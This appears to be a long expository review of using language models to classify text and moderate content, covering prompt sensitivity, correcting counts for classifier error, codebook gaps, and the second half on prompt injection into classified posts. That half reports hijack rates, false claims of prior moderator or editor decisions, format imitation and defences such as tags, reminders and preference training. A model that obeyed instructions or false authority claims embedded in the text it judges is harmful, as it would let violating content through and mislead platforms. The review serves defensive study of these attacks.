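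Moving an exception from the middle of a policy to the front should not affect verdicts, but it changed 6% to 9% of them in three of the four smaller models. Some of these changes occurred on transcripts that human annotators had found clear. The models' ranking by sensitivity also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four under the main policy and the most sensitive under another, so a team has to run such a test on its own rules.

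Gemini 3 Flash returned a malformed record instead of a readable verdict on 153 of 735 reworded requests. Counting each of these as a changed verdict would raise the average share of its verdicts that changed under equivalent rewrites from 7.6% to 26.6%.

Switching models changes the results more than rewording the request does. On the same transcripts, pairs of models agreed on only 63% to 88% of verdicts. Two releases of the same model can also differ considerably. GPT-3.5's recall on Reddit comments, for example, fell between March and June 2023.

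Tests on actual moderation tasks are less complete. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Gemma 4 gave the same verdict on 95% of randomly chosen posts however much detail the policy contained, and Qwen 3.5 did so on 96%. Most random posts are harmless and easy to let through, which raises these figures. When the policy also gave reasons for its rules, both models stopped flagging 1% to 2% of all the posts. That is a large share of the flagged posts if a model flags only a few per cent.

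In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on requests that users of a music service had typed to create playlists. Moderators had labelled 2,115 of the requests, and the experiment used six categories, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". The researchers rewrote the policy with different punctuation, with bullet points and sections, in fewer words, in more words and in a style meant for human annotators. The bulleted version was the most accurate and the wordy version the least. Switching the policy between plain text and formats such as JSON, XML and YAML also changed accuracy. In a separate test, adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, so the wordy version probably did worse because of padding rather than length.

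The prompt with new punctuation and the shortened prompt were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but their accuracy on individual categories differed, so they made different mistakes. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of texts may agree on every text or disagree on as many as 42%.

### What errors do to a count

The measured share $m$, meaning the share of texts that a classifier flags, follows from the true share $q$, the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$:

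$$m = q\,r + (1-q)\,f$$

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.06, and hate speech rises from 4% of posts to 6%.

| | True share | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| After | 6% | 5.1% | 5.6% | 10.7% |

Hate speech has grown by half, but the measured share has grown by only about 17%. False positives add nearly the same amount to the measured share before and after the increase, so the measured share is too high and its relative increase too small.

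The formula also shows how much a trivial change in the prompt can distort a count. In Hu's tests on the WildGuard benchmark, Gemma 2 9B had a false-positive rate of 25% and missed 12% of harmful texts. After Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the rates were 6% and 30%. On a balanced test set, the model's accuracy is about 82% either way. On a platform where 5% of texts are harmful, it would flag 28% of texts with the original letters and 9% with the swapped ones. Gemma 2 is a small, old model, and newer ones are likely to be steadier. But if the prompt or model changes partway through a series of monthly counts, the counts can suddenly fall or rise for reasons unrelated to the posts.

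Random variation between runs distorts a count less than a systematic shift does, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* estimates that unstable labels could change its main result, that 26.1% of files have vulnerabilities, by at most about 1.4 percentage points. However, the language model could overrule the other checks for only 12.7% of the files, so unstable labels could shift a count more if it relied on the model for every text.

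### Correcting a count

If the error rates are known, anyone can solve the formula for the true share:

$$q = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, $(0.0916 - 0.06)/(0.85 - 0.06)$ gives 4%, and the same calculation with 0.1074 gives 6%. The correction works only if the recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both periods as in the sample used to measure them. Suppose the true share stays at 4%, but a terrorist attack leads more people to quote hateful posts to condemn them, which raises the false-positive rate from 6% to 7%. The measured share rises to 10.1% and the "corrected" share to 5.2%, so the analyst reports a 30% increase that didn't happen. Comparisons between groups can be wrong in the same way when the classifier makes more mistakes on one group's dialect.

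The error rates are also estimates. If a team measures the false-positive rate on 500 harmless posts, the sampling error in that rate alone makes the corrected 4% uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

A safer method is to draw a random sample from the very texts being counted and have people label it. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, set out a version of this called prediction-powered inference. The analyst runs the model on all $N$ texts, compares it with people on a random sample of $n$, and subtracts the average difference. With $f(X)$ equal to 1 if the model flags text $X$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ for the human label:

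$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

Suppose the model flags 9.2% of 100,000 posts. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, it flags 92 and people flag 40. The model's share in the sample is 5.2 points higher than the human share, and subtracting that difference from 9.2% gives a corrected share of 4.0%. The analyst does not have to assume that error rates from another dataset apply, but tracking a trend requires a new human sample for each period.

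Adding the model's labels can make the estimate less precise. In this example, the combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points, compared with ±1.2 points for the 1,000 human labels alone. The model makes so many false positives that its errors vary more than the human labels do. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the interval would be ±0.8 points, and the model's labels would clearly be worth the effort. For rare categories, a classifier needs a very low false-positive rate to improve the estimate from a good human sample.

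### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Social scientists usually test whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues checked how often such tests give a different result with model labels than with human ones. They tested 2,361 hypotheses using 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks.

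The measure of risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a significant difference and those where they don't. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 31% for the largest models and about 50% for the smallest. By the same measure, declaring "no difference" half the time and otherwise choosing a direction at random would be wrong 62.5% of the time. Models missed real differences more often than they found false ones. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. It approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold of significance, where the human result is itself uncertain.

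A dishonest researcher who searched for a model and prompt that gave a false result would usually find one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference, and for 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, the search would cover 90 or more combinations, but readers of the published paper would see only the one the researcher chose. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. No style of prompt was reliably safer, although the choice of prompt could determine an individual result.

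The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which made the tasks easier than real ones.

They also tested 21 ways of using a small human-labelled sample. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference tested as significant. Mixing human and model labels without correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Two statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference brought false discoveries down to the intended level, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was about 20%. The choice of method therefore depends on whether false discoveries or missed differences are worse, and adding many model labels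 does not make up for having few human ones.

### When the codebook is incomplete

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. That assumption fails if the codebook leaves out a distinction that matters, because people and the model will then make the same mistake.

Halterman and Keith illustrate this with a simulation in which peaceful protests slightly increase an outcome, such as votes against the government, and violent events strongly reduce it. They compared a complete codebook, which excludes violence by protesters, with an incomplete one that doesn't mention it. For each codebook, they generated 1,000 human labels that follow it perfectly and 10,000 model labels with random errors added, then applied one of the corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested, repeating the process 250 times. The estimates were right on average with the complete codebook, and a more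 accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, they were wrong on average however accurate the model was.

The simulation used no real texts or language models, and the size of the bias depends on the numbers that Halterman and Keith chose. The logic holds whatever the numbers, and real codebooks do differ on whether to count events where protesters are violent. ACLED, a widely used conflict dataset, excludes them, while the Crowd Counting Consortium includes them. Halterman and Keith argue that language models make such differences easier to overlook, because a human annotator would ask whether a riot counts as a protest, while a model returns a plausible label without asking.

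An analyst can use the model's errors to look for these gaps. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit that first finds the categories with the worst scores and the pairs the model most often confuses. A person then reads five to ten texts for each problem and decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the human label is doubtful or the codebook is unclear. The analyst revises the codebook only if it is unclear, then tests the revision on new texts.

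Llama 3.3 70B did worst on the category "other", which the codebook on political violence in Pakistan defined mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. The codebook also allowed the label "assassination" for any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. After Tai and Li clarified both entries, F1 on 1,045 new texts rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for "riot", which they had not changed. They left another weak category unchanged because human coders had given different labels to near-identical reports of soldiers destroying militants' houses.

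Their other codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits by who gets the credit or blame. Its original coders, who had trained together, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, but coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Some of the rules evidently existed only in the first team's discussions. One revision to this codebook raised Gemma 4's F1 for shared credit by 0.04 but lowered Llama's by 0.03. A gain for one model is therefore weak evidence that a definition has become clearer. Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 shows closer agreement with the existing labels but does not show that the new rule captures the concept better.

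Disagreement between models can point to unclear rules before anyone has labelled much. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders label texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that divided the people, and clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement both among people and between people and models. The human coders were the three researchers, so other coders might differ more. For texts that stay ambiguous, the researchers propose reporting a range for the final estimate instead of treating one person's label as the truth.

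He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, also used disagreement to save experts' time. Six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the codebook from those explanations. With the new version, the models matched 64.9% of the experts' agreed labels, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that the experts had revised by hand over six months.

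## Instructions inside the text being classified

The person who writes a post can also change the wording of the request sent to the model, because the request includes the post. If the post contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of judging the post.

### How a post can act as an instruction

A language model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the policy or from the post. The model also receives each token's position, but this doesn't show who wrote the token. The markers in a chat format are tokens too, so a post can imitate them.

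The model then combines information from all the tokens. In simplified form, with $\alpha_j$ for the weight that the model gives to token $j$ and $v_j$ for the information it takes from that token, the point at which it forms its verdict receives

$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{policy}} \alpha_j v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{post}} \alpha_j v_j$$

A classifier must give the post some weight to judge it, so developers can't simply remove the post's influence on the result. Training usually teaches the model to treat the post as evidence and the policy as the instruction, but this learned behavior can fail. Developers also train chat models to carry out requests, which makes the model more likely to follow a request inside a post.

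Pant and colleagues argue that no model of this design can come with a guarantee against such failures. Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV measures how different the two sources look. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. Embeddings of policies and posts certainly overlap, because both contain words such as "you" and "should". In later layers the model may have worked out which part is the post, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of proving one. Their argument is a reason not to expect perfect protection from training alone, but it gives no idea of how often models fail.

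*ASIDE* (2025) provides experimental evidence that a model is less likely to obey instructions inside a text when that text is marked as data. It describes a model that marks text by using separate embeddings for instructions and for data. The researchers gave it 1,000 inputs with an instruction hidden in the data, then repeated the test with instruction embeddings for the hidden text only. The model carried out the hidden instruction almost twice as often in the second test. The words were the same both times, so the change of embeddings caused the difference. However, the model sometimes obeyed the hidden text even when it had data embeddings.

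### Three outcomes

Suppose a moderation model has to answer "flag" or "allow", and a post that breaks the rule also contains an instruction.

| Outcome | What the model does | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Another task | Translates the post, or answers a question in it | Text that is not a verdict |
| The author's verdict | Returns "allow" | A valid category |
| An unusable answer | Refuses, or returns a malformed record | Nothing that matches a category |

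A program can usually detect the first and third outcomes because the reply is not on the list of categories. But if the program publishes every post that has no valid verdict, a refusal has the same effect as "allow". This check can't detect the second outcome, a hijack, because the reply looks exactly like an ordinary verdict.

Of these three outcomes, only a hijack can occur with a typed decision model or with a program that reads the probabilities of the category names. With three or more categories, an embedded instruction can also make the model choose a wrong category that the instruction's author did not ask for. Some studies therefore report both how often the verdict becomes wrong and how often it becomes the one the instruction's author wanted.

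### The first systematic measurements

Early reports of prompt injection mostly described individual cases. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) defined the problem and measured it across tasks and models. They call the user's task, which consists of an instruction $s$ and a text $x$, the target task. The model normally returns $f(s \oplus x)$, where $\oplus$ joins the two texts in order. An attacker replaces $x$ with an altered version $\tilde{x}$ so that the model completes a different task, called the injected task. This definition covers the first two outcomes in the table but not an unusable answer.

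Their seven tasks included sentiment analysis, hate detection, spam detection and summarisation. Each served both as a target task and as an injected task, which gave 49 combinations. An injected task consisted of an instruction and a second text to process. When both tasks were hate detection, for example, the original text was hateful and the second text was not, so the attack succeeded if the model answered "not hateful". For each combination, Liu and colleagues sampled $n = 100$ pairs of texts and calculated a success value:

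$$\text{ASV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M\bigl[f(s \oplus \tilde{x}_i),\, y_i\bigr]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to the injected task. In classification, $M$ is 1 if the model's reply matches that answer and 0 otherwise. For summaries and grammar corrections, $M$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The matching rate is calculated the same way but compares the reply with the answer the model gives when it receives the injected task alone. It better measures whether the model switched tasks, because it does not penalise a model for doing the injected task badly.

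The table gives results for GPT-4 under the strongest of five types of attack.

| Target task | Accuracy without an attack | Success value, all injected tasks | Matching rate, all injected tasks | Success value, same task injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate detection | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Spam detection | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

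The success values in the third column are close to the maximum, since GPT-4 averaged only 0.76 on the injected tasks when it received them directly. It did them almost as well when they were inside somebody else's text.

The last column comes closest to measuring whether an attacker can control the verdict. GPT-4 nearly always returned the sentiment of the attacker's text instead of the review's. The lower figure for hate detection is harder to interpret because GPT-4 misjudged about a fifth of those texts even without an attack, so some of the apparently successful attacks may be ordinary errors. With 100 pairs, the figure is also uncertain by about 9 points either way.

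Across all ten models and all combinations, the success value averaged 0.62 and the matching rate 0.78. Hate detection was typical, at 0.63 and 0.78. GPT-4 was the most affected, and the success value generally rose with model size (correlation 0.63). Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence for this is limited, since only ten models were tested and the sizes of some commercial ones are unconfirmed. Developers have since begun training models to give embedded instructions less authority, so the pattern may not hold today.

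The attacks worked on GPT-4 even though the requests put the instruction in the system message and the text in the user message, as OpenAI recommends for its own moderation model. Adding labelled examples of the target task also gave little protection.

### Accidental requests

A text can contain a request that is not meant to manipulate the classifier. A review may end by asking how to repair a zip, and a chat model may answer the question instead of labelling the review. If a post asks for something dangerous, the model may refuse to respond, even though its task is only to decide whether the post breaks a rule. These problems arise constantly in chatbot moderation, because nearly every text being classified is a request.

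There seems to be no published rate for such accidents in sentiment analysis or moderation. The high rates of missing answers that Dong and colleagues found in the gpt-oss models could include many refusals, but they did not report refusals separately from other failures or say how many texts contained a request.

The simplest attack in Liu and colleagues' study added a second task to the end of the text without trying to cancel the original instruction. Its success value with GPT-4 still averaged 0.62 across the 49 task combinations. A post that happens to end with a request can closely resemble this attack, so the result gives a rough idea of the risk. Accidental failures are probably less common, though, because the study's added tasks were complete and written for a language model, while questions in real posts usually address other people. Current models may also be better at recognising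 which request comes from the user.

A team can measure the accidental rate on its own texts by selecting posts that contain questions or requests, having people label them, and counting the model's wrong and missing verdicts separately. Comparing the results with those for similar posts without requests would show how many of the failures come from the requests.

### News topics in November 2026

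In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five current systems by having them sort 200 news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The systems were GPT-6 Luna, used through OpenAI's decision interface; the general models Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Flash; open-bosun, an open typed decision model; and an older kind of classifier that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

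For each article, the researchers picked a wrong topic at random and added text that named it. They used five types of added text, including a command, a false note about an earlier decision and a machine-readable label. They put each type in three positions (before the article, after it and in a separate notes field), which made 15 versions of every article.

The five systems classified 78% to 90% of the clean articles correctly. Yao and colleagues excluded articles that a system had already misclassified as the attacker's topic, and counted a remaining call as a hijack if the system chose that topic once the text was added. The added text hijacked 15% to 54% of the remaining calls. None of the prompts included the basic precaution of telling the model to disregard instructions in the text.

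The share of calls hijacked understates how many articles were vulnerable. When the researchers ran the same 15 versions again, at least one version hijacked the classification of 158 to 181 of the 200 articles, depending on the system. Most individual attempts failed against Kimi K3, but at least one version still worked on 158 articles. An attacker who can post the same thing several times therefore has a better chance than the rate per call suggests.

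Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on encyclopaedia entries, which are easy to sort, and on questions from an advice website, whose categories are easy to confuse. The table shows the percentage of all 1,800 calls that ended in a hijack, calculated from the published counts. The rates would be slightly higher if only eligible calls were counted.

| System | Encyclopaedia entries | Website questions |
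|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 3 | 29 |
| open-bosun | 30 | 39 |
| Older classifier | 25 | 24 |

Kimi and Qwen rarely followed the added instructions when the right answer was obvious. GPT-6 Luna classified 99.5% of the clean encyclopaedia entries correctly, but it followed added instructions almost as often on these entries as on the harder questions. High accuracy on ordinary texts therefore doesn't show that a model will resist such instructions. The two tasks used different added texts, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

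### Sentiment and unsafe content

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for typed decision models, provides some of the few recent figures for sentiment and moderation. It includes four types of embedded text: a direct command, a request to check the answer, a short note and plain repetition of a category name. Each appeared either after the text to be judged or after the question. Placing it after the question requires access to the classifier's prompt, which someone writing a post normally does not have.

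The table gives the percentage of initially correct verdicts that changed to the attacker's. Lan and colleagues tested 50 film-review sentences and 60 texts from a safety dataset.

| Model | Sentiment, choice from a list | Sentiment, yes/no question | Unsafe content, choice from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.0 | 57.1 | 21.7 |
| KEV | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| AutoTrust | 81.6 | 100.0 | 11.9 |
| OpenJEV | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
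| Bosun | 21.3 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Liquid D1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

A text counts as hijacked if any of its eight versions succeeded, including those with access to the prompt. The figures therefore overstate the success of someone who can only write a post and gets one attempt, but they are still useful for comparing models. OpenJEV was hijacked on nearly every text and KEV on hardly any. The attacks changed only one of Jev's verdicts when it chose between "positive" and "negative", but more than half when the same task was a yes/no question. A seemingly harmless change of format can therefore make a system much easier to manipulate.

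Attackers can disrupt a system more easily than they can get a particular answer from it. Across all tasks, when the embedded text appeared only after the text to be judged, at least one of the four types made Jev's verdict wrong on 46.3% of inputs and produced the attacker's verdict on 41.9%. For KEV, the figures were 19.0% and 15.4%. The gap was much wider when a model had to give a score on a scale. Under attack, OpenJEV scored every agent transcript in its test wrongly, but gave the attacker's score to only 10% of them.

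The fourth type contained no instruction, only a category name repeated after the text. It produced the attacker's verdict on 31.9% of inputs for Bosun and 10.5% for Jev. This fits the finding that category names can outweigh definitions, since the name seems to affect the verdict even when it appears in the text instead of the list of options.

### Altered wording and embedded instructions

Lan and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness, meaning whether a verdict stays correct when a text is altered with spelling errors, synonyms or restructured sentences that don't change its meaning. They then gave 30 models a selection of altered texts and a selection of texts with embedded instructions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the 24 models that were not used to choose those texts.

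| Model | Original text | Altered wording | Original text | Embedded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux-9B | 85.1 | 61.7 | 79.1 | 58.6 |
| OneJev-27B | 87.2 | 62.4 | 89.6 | 8.3 |
| InnerJev-27B | 90.8 | 70.2 | 88.5 | 11.2 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 91.4 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 57.2 |
| Perplexity's model | 94.3 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 36.9 |

Lux-9B and OneJev-27B were equally accurate when the text's wording was altered, but their accuracy differed by 50 points when the text contained embedded instructions. Across all 24 models, the published accuracies under these two kinds of attack have a rank correlation of about −0.1, so a model's rank on one is practically no help in predicting its rank on the other.

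Lan and colleagues give the example of GLiNER2.5, a small model. Altered wording made 11.4% of its correct verdicts wrong, the lowest share of any model, but embedded instructions hijacked 55.3%. The example is weaker than it seems because GLiNER2.5 classified only about half of the original texts correctly.

The lack of a relationship makes sense, because the two tests require different abilities. A model has to recover the meaning of a misspelled review, whereas resisting an embedded instruction may require it to understand the instruction and still not follow it.

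These accuracies are lower than a platform should expect on normal traffic, because Lan and colleagues favoured texts that had already fooled several of the six models they used for selection.

### Why measured rates differ so much

Other studies report far fewer hijacks. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev on 510 cases in which it had to choose an action for an AI agent. Malicious text shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely made it choose the action the attacker wanted. The success rate was 1.8%, rising to 3.5% after the attacker adapted the text to the model. In *DecisionRobust*, by contrast, at least one version produced the attacker's choice in 96.7% of the cases where Jev had to select a software function.

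Dong and colleagues repeated their moderation tests with an embedded instruction placed before the text and found little effect. Performance fell slightly when models had to name every violation in a text and stayed about the same when the rules changed between platforms. This is encouraging because the task resembles real moderation, but the test was mild, since it used only one kind of attack in one position.

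Differences in study design explain part of this range. Some studies count single calls, while others count a text as hijacked if any of several versions works. Some let the attacker change the team's prompt. The difficulty of the decision matters too, since Wu and Lim link Jev's few hijacks partly to cases where its first choice had only a small lead. A hijack rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, task, format and attack. None of these studies shows how often the largest current chat models are hijacked on sentiment or moderation texts, and the results for smaller systems vary too widely to support a guess.

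### False claims about the text

Text can mislead a model without giving it a command, by making a false claim that supports the wrong label. Yao and colleagues tested, among other texts, a note claiming that editors had already assigned the article to a category. GPT-6 Luna classified one sports article as sports with a probability of 1.00, but when a note was added saying that editors had filed it under world news, the model chose world news with a probability of 0.80. In a run with 200 other articles, this type of note hijacked 60% of GPT-6 Luna's eligible calls, 27% of Kimi K3's and 21% of Qwen 3.8 Flash's.

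A classifier never needs to obey commands in the text it judges, so the team can forbid this without exceptions, though the model may still break the rule. No equally simple rule exists for claims, because a classifier that ignored every statement would have nothing to classify. The model should count a reviewer's statement that a tent leaked as evidence, but a statement that a moderator has already approved the review should not decide the verdict.

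In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose that a text counts as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one of their examples, an AI agent has to settle a refund using the platform's order record, and the buyer's evidence states a higher amount. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the false figure is an injection. If the agent only has to report the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, the buyer is the proper source, so a false reason is misinformation, which takes independent evidence to detect.

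Reviewers are the best authority on their own opinions, so a closing statement that they are satisfied is good evidence of positive sentiment, even if some of them are lying. People who post on a platform have no such authority over whether their posts break its rules. Their statements about intent are harder to judge. If someone describes a threat as a joke, that is relevant under a rule about intent, but someone making a real threat would write the same thing to get it past the moderators.

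Even people find this boundary difficult. Two annotators checked whether each of Zhang and colleagues' 111 draft cases met the three conditions for an injection. They agreed on only 84.7% of cases for the condition about authority, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two, although the researchers had designed the cases to have a clear answer.

The text alone also doesn't show whether a claim about an earlier verdict is true. Someone appealing against a removal may correctly say that a moderator approved the post last week. To check this, the model would need the platform's record, and the policy would have to state that only the record counts. False verdicts may be especially hard to recognise when the prompt contains past decisions as examples, as in Mazzoni and Failla's experiments, because the model is then supposed to learn from other verdicts in the same request.

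Zhang and colleagues compared commands and claims in 90 simulated cases with five language models acting as agents. On average, false statements about the rules, the available options or the current situation succeeded more often than texts that only stated the outcome the attacker wanted. The agents used software tools rather than classifying posts, so the comparison may not carry over exactly. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) examines false claims in comments on web pages and concludes that typed decision models are vulnerable because they skip written reasoning. It also studies how models choose actions rather than how they classify text.

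Added text may change a model's verdict without mentioning it. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added short, ordinary-looking background details to questions about knowledge, reasoning and tool choice. The details were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, but they moved 61.4% to 73.2% of initially correct decisions to a wrong option that the researchers had picked in advance. Such details contain no commands, so a filter that looks for commands would not detect them. An automated search had up to 64 attempts at each decision, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker who can query the model, not to an ordinary post.

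## Tests of defences against embedded instructions

Most defences target commands in a post, and few address false claims. Many tests also measure only whether the model abandons its task, which a program can usually detect anyway, and not whether its verdict changes.

### The layout of the request

The easiest defence is to rearrange the request. A team can put the task in the system message, mark where the post begins and ends, and repeat the task after the post so that the real instruction comes last.

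Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested six layouts on 500 film-review sentences, each with an embedded instruction to output a set phrase, such as a film quotation, instead of "Positive" or "Negative". Each layout in the table keeps the features of the one above it and adds another. The figures show how many of the 500 instructions each model followed.

| Feature added | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
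|---|---|---|
| None: task and review in one user message | 178 | 458 |
| Task moved to the system message | 265 | 481 |
| Tags around the review | 43 | 343 |
| The word "Output:" after the review | 50 | 379 |
| Reminder of the task after the review | 0 | 25 |
| Warning to ignore instructions in the review | 0 | 1 |

Moving the task to the system message, as OpenAI recommends for its moderation model, made both models follow more of the embedded instructions, possibly because the user message then contains only the review and the embedded instruction is the only request in it. The reminder made the biggest difference to the larger model. Because the features were added cumulatively, the test doesn't show how well a reminder would work without tags.

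With a simple layout, the larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one, but with the strongest layout it was nearly as safe. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the share of embedded instructions that each model would resist, averaged over four tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the estimate rose from 0.21 with the simplest layout to 0.84 with the strongest, while for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B it rose only from 0.42 to 0.52. The earlier finding that larger models are easier to manipulate may therefore depend on how the request is written. The task also matters, since Qwen3-32B still followed 190 of 500 embedded instructions when its task was translation, even with the strongest layout.

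These results provide little evidence about hijacked verdicts. A program that accepts only "Positive" or "Negative" would have rejected every film quotation. The reminder also told the model to output only one of those two words, which rules out a film quotation but not obedience to an embedded instruction to answer "Positive".

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) directly measured how often GPT-4o-mini gave wrong verdicts on entries in computer security logs, parts of which an attacker can write. The table shows the percentage of 120 malicious entries that the model labelled benign under two types of embedded text. The last two columns each show results for the tags and warning plus one more defence.

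| Embedded text | No defence | Tags and a warning | With a keyword filter | With fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Imitation of the system's own format | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |

Tags and a warning that their contents were untrusted prevented most of the errors caused by false claims of authority, but none of those caused by imitations of the system's format. The figures have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points.

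Other ways of marking text have looked better in tests. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), Hines and colleagues tested a method called Spotlighting in 2024 and found that it reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. They warned that a fixed marking scheme offers less protection once an attacker knows it.

A team can also add a rule about how to treat claims. *Too Fast to Doubt?* tested two such rules on four typed decision models, which had to answer arithmetic questions from records on a web page. A comment on the page made a false claim that supported a wrong answer. A rule to ignore outside information cut the share of successful attacks on Jev from 62% to 10%, with little change in accuracy on clean pages. With the same rule, 42% of attacks on OpenAI's decision interface succeeded. A rule to weigh outside information cautiously made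 the models less likely to accept a false answer, but three of the four became more likely to accept a false reading of the records.

A moderation team can't apply the first rule in full, because the untrusted post is also the evidence for the verdict.

A reminder can also come after the model has answered. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), models judged whether posts were hateful and then received feedback from a reviewer who argued for the wrong verdict. A further prompt asked them to reassess the post without relying on the feedback. This improved Qwen3-8B's performance by up to 22% on one dataset, but performance stayed clearly below its original level. The prompt was much better at restoring the correct verdict on harmless posts than on hateful ones, so it may have worked partly by making the model less likely to flag any post. The pressure in this study came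 from outside the post, and the prompt might work differently against a claim embedded in the post itself.

Each of these changes also rewords the request, which can change verdicts on ordinary posts. A team that adds tags or a reminder has to measure the classifier's accuracy again on posts without embedded instructions.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources, an approach that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 as an instruction hierarchy. For a classifier, that would mean following the policy in the system message regardless of any instructions in the post.

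Wu and Lim describe two later methods, both published in 2025. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured input and trains the model to keep them apart. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one that follows the legitimate instruction and one that follows the embedded one. The usual way to train on such pairs is to minimise a loss of this form:

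$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^{+}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y^{-}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request with the embedded instruction, $y^{+}$ is the answer to the real task and $y^{-}$ is the answer the attacker wants. $P$ is an answer's probability under the model in training, and $P_0$ is its probability before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes from the original model. If a negative review ends with an instruction to answer "positive", the loss falls as the model gives "negative" a higher probability than it did before training and "positive" a lower one.

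Such training can teach a model to recognise familiar attacks without teaching it to rank sources. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, direct commands never made GPT-4o-mini label a malicious entry benign, even without a defence in the prompt. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models against the best-known wording. But the model accepted 68% of the false claims of authority, which came from the same untrusted part of the log.

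Qin and colleagues' second layout puts the task in the system message and the embedded instruction in the user message, so it tests fairly directly whether a model ranks the system message first. Qwen3-32B followed the embedded instruction 96% of the time, so whatever training it had received, it did not reliably rank the messages that way. GPT-6 Luna, a newer commercial model, was also hijacked frequently in the news-topic tests.

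None of these results isolates the effect of training, because nobody compared the same model with and without it. *ASIDE* did isolate the effect of separate embeddings, and found that they made a model less likely to obey hidden instructions, though the model still obeyed some.

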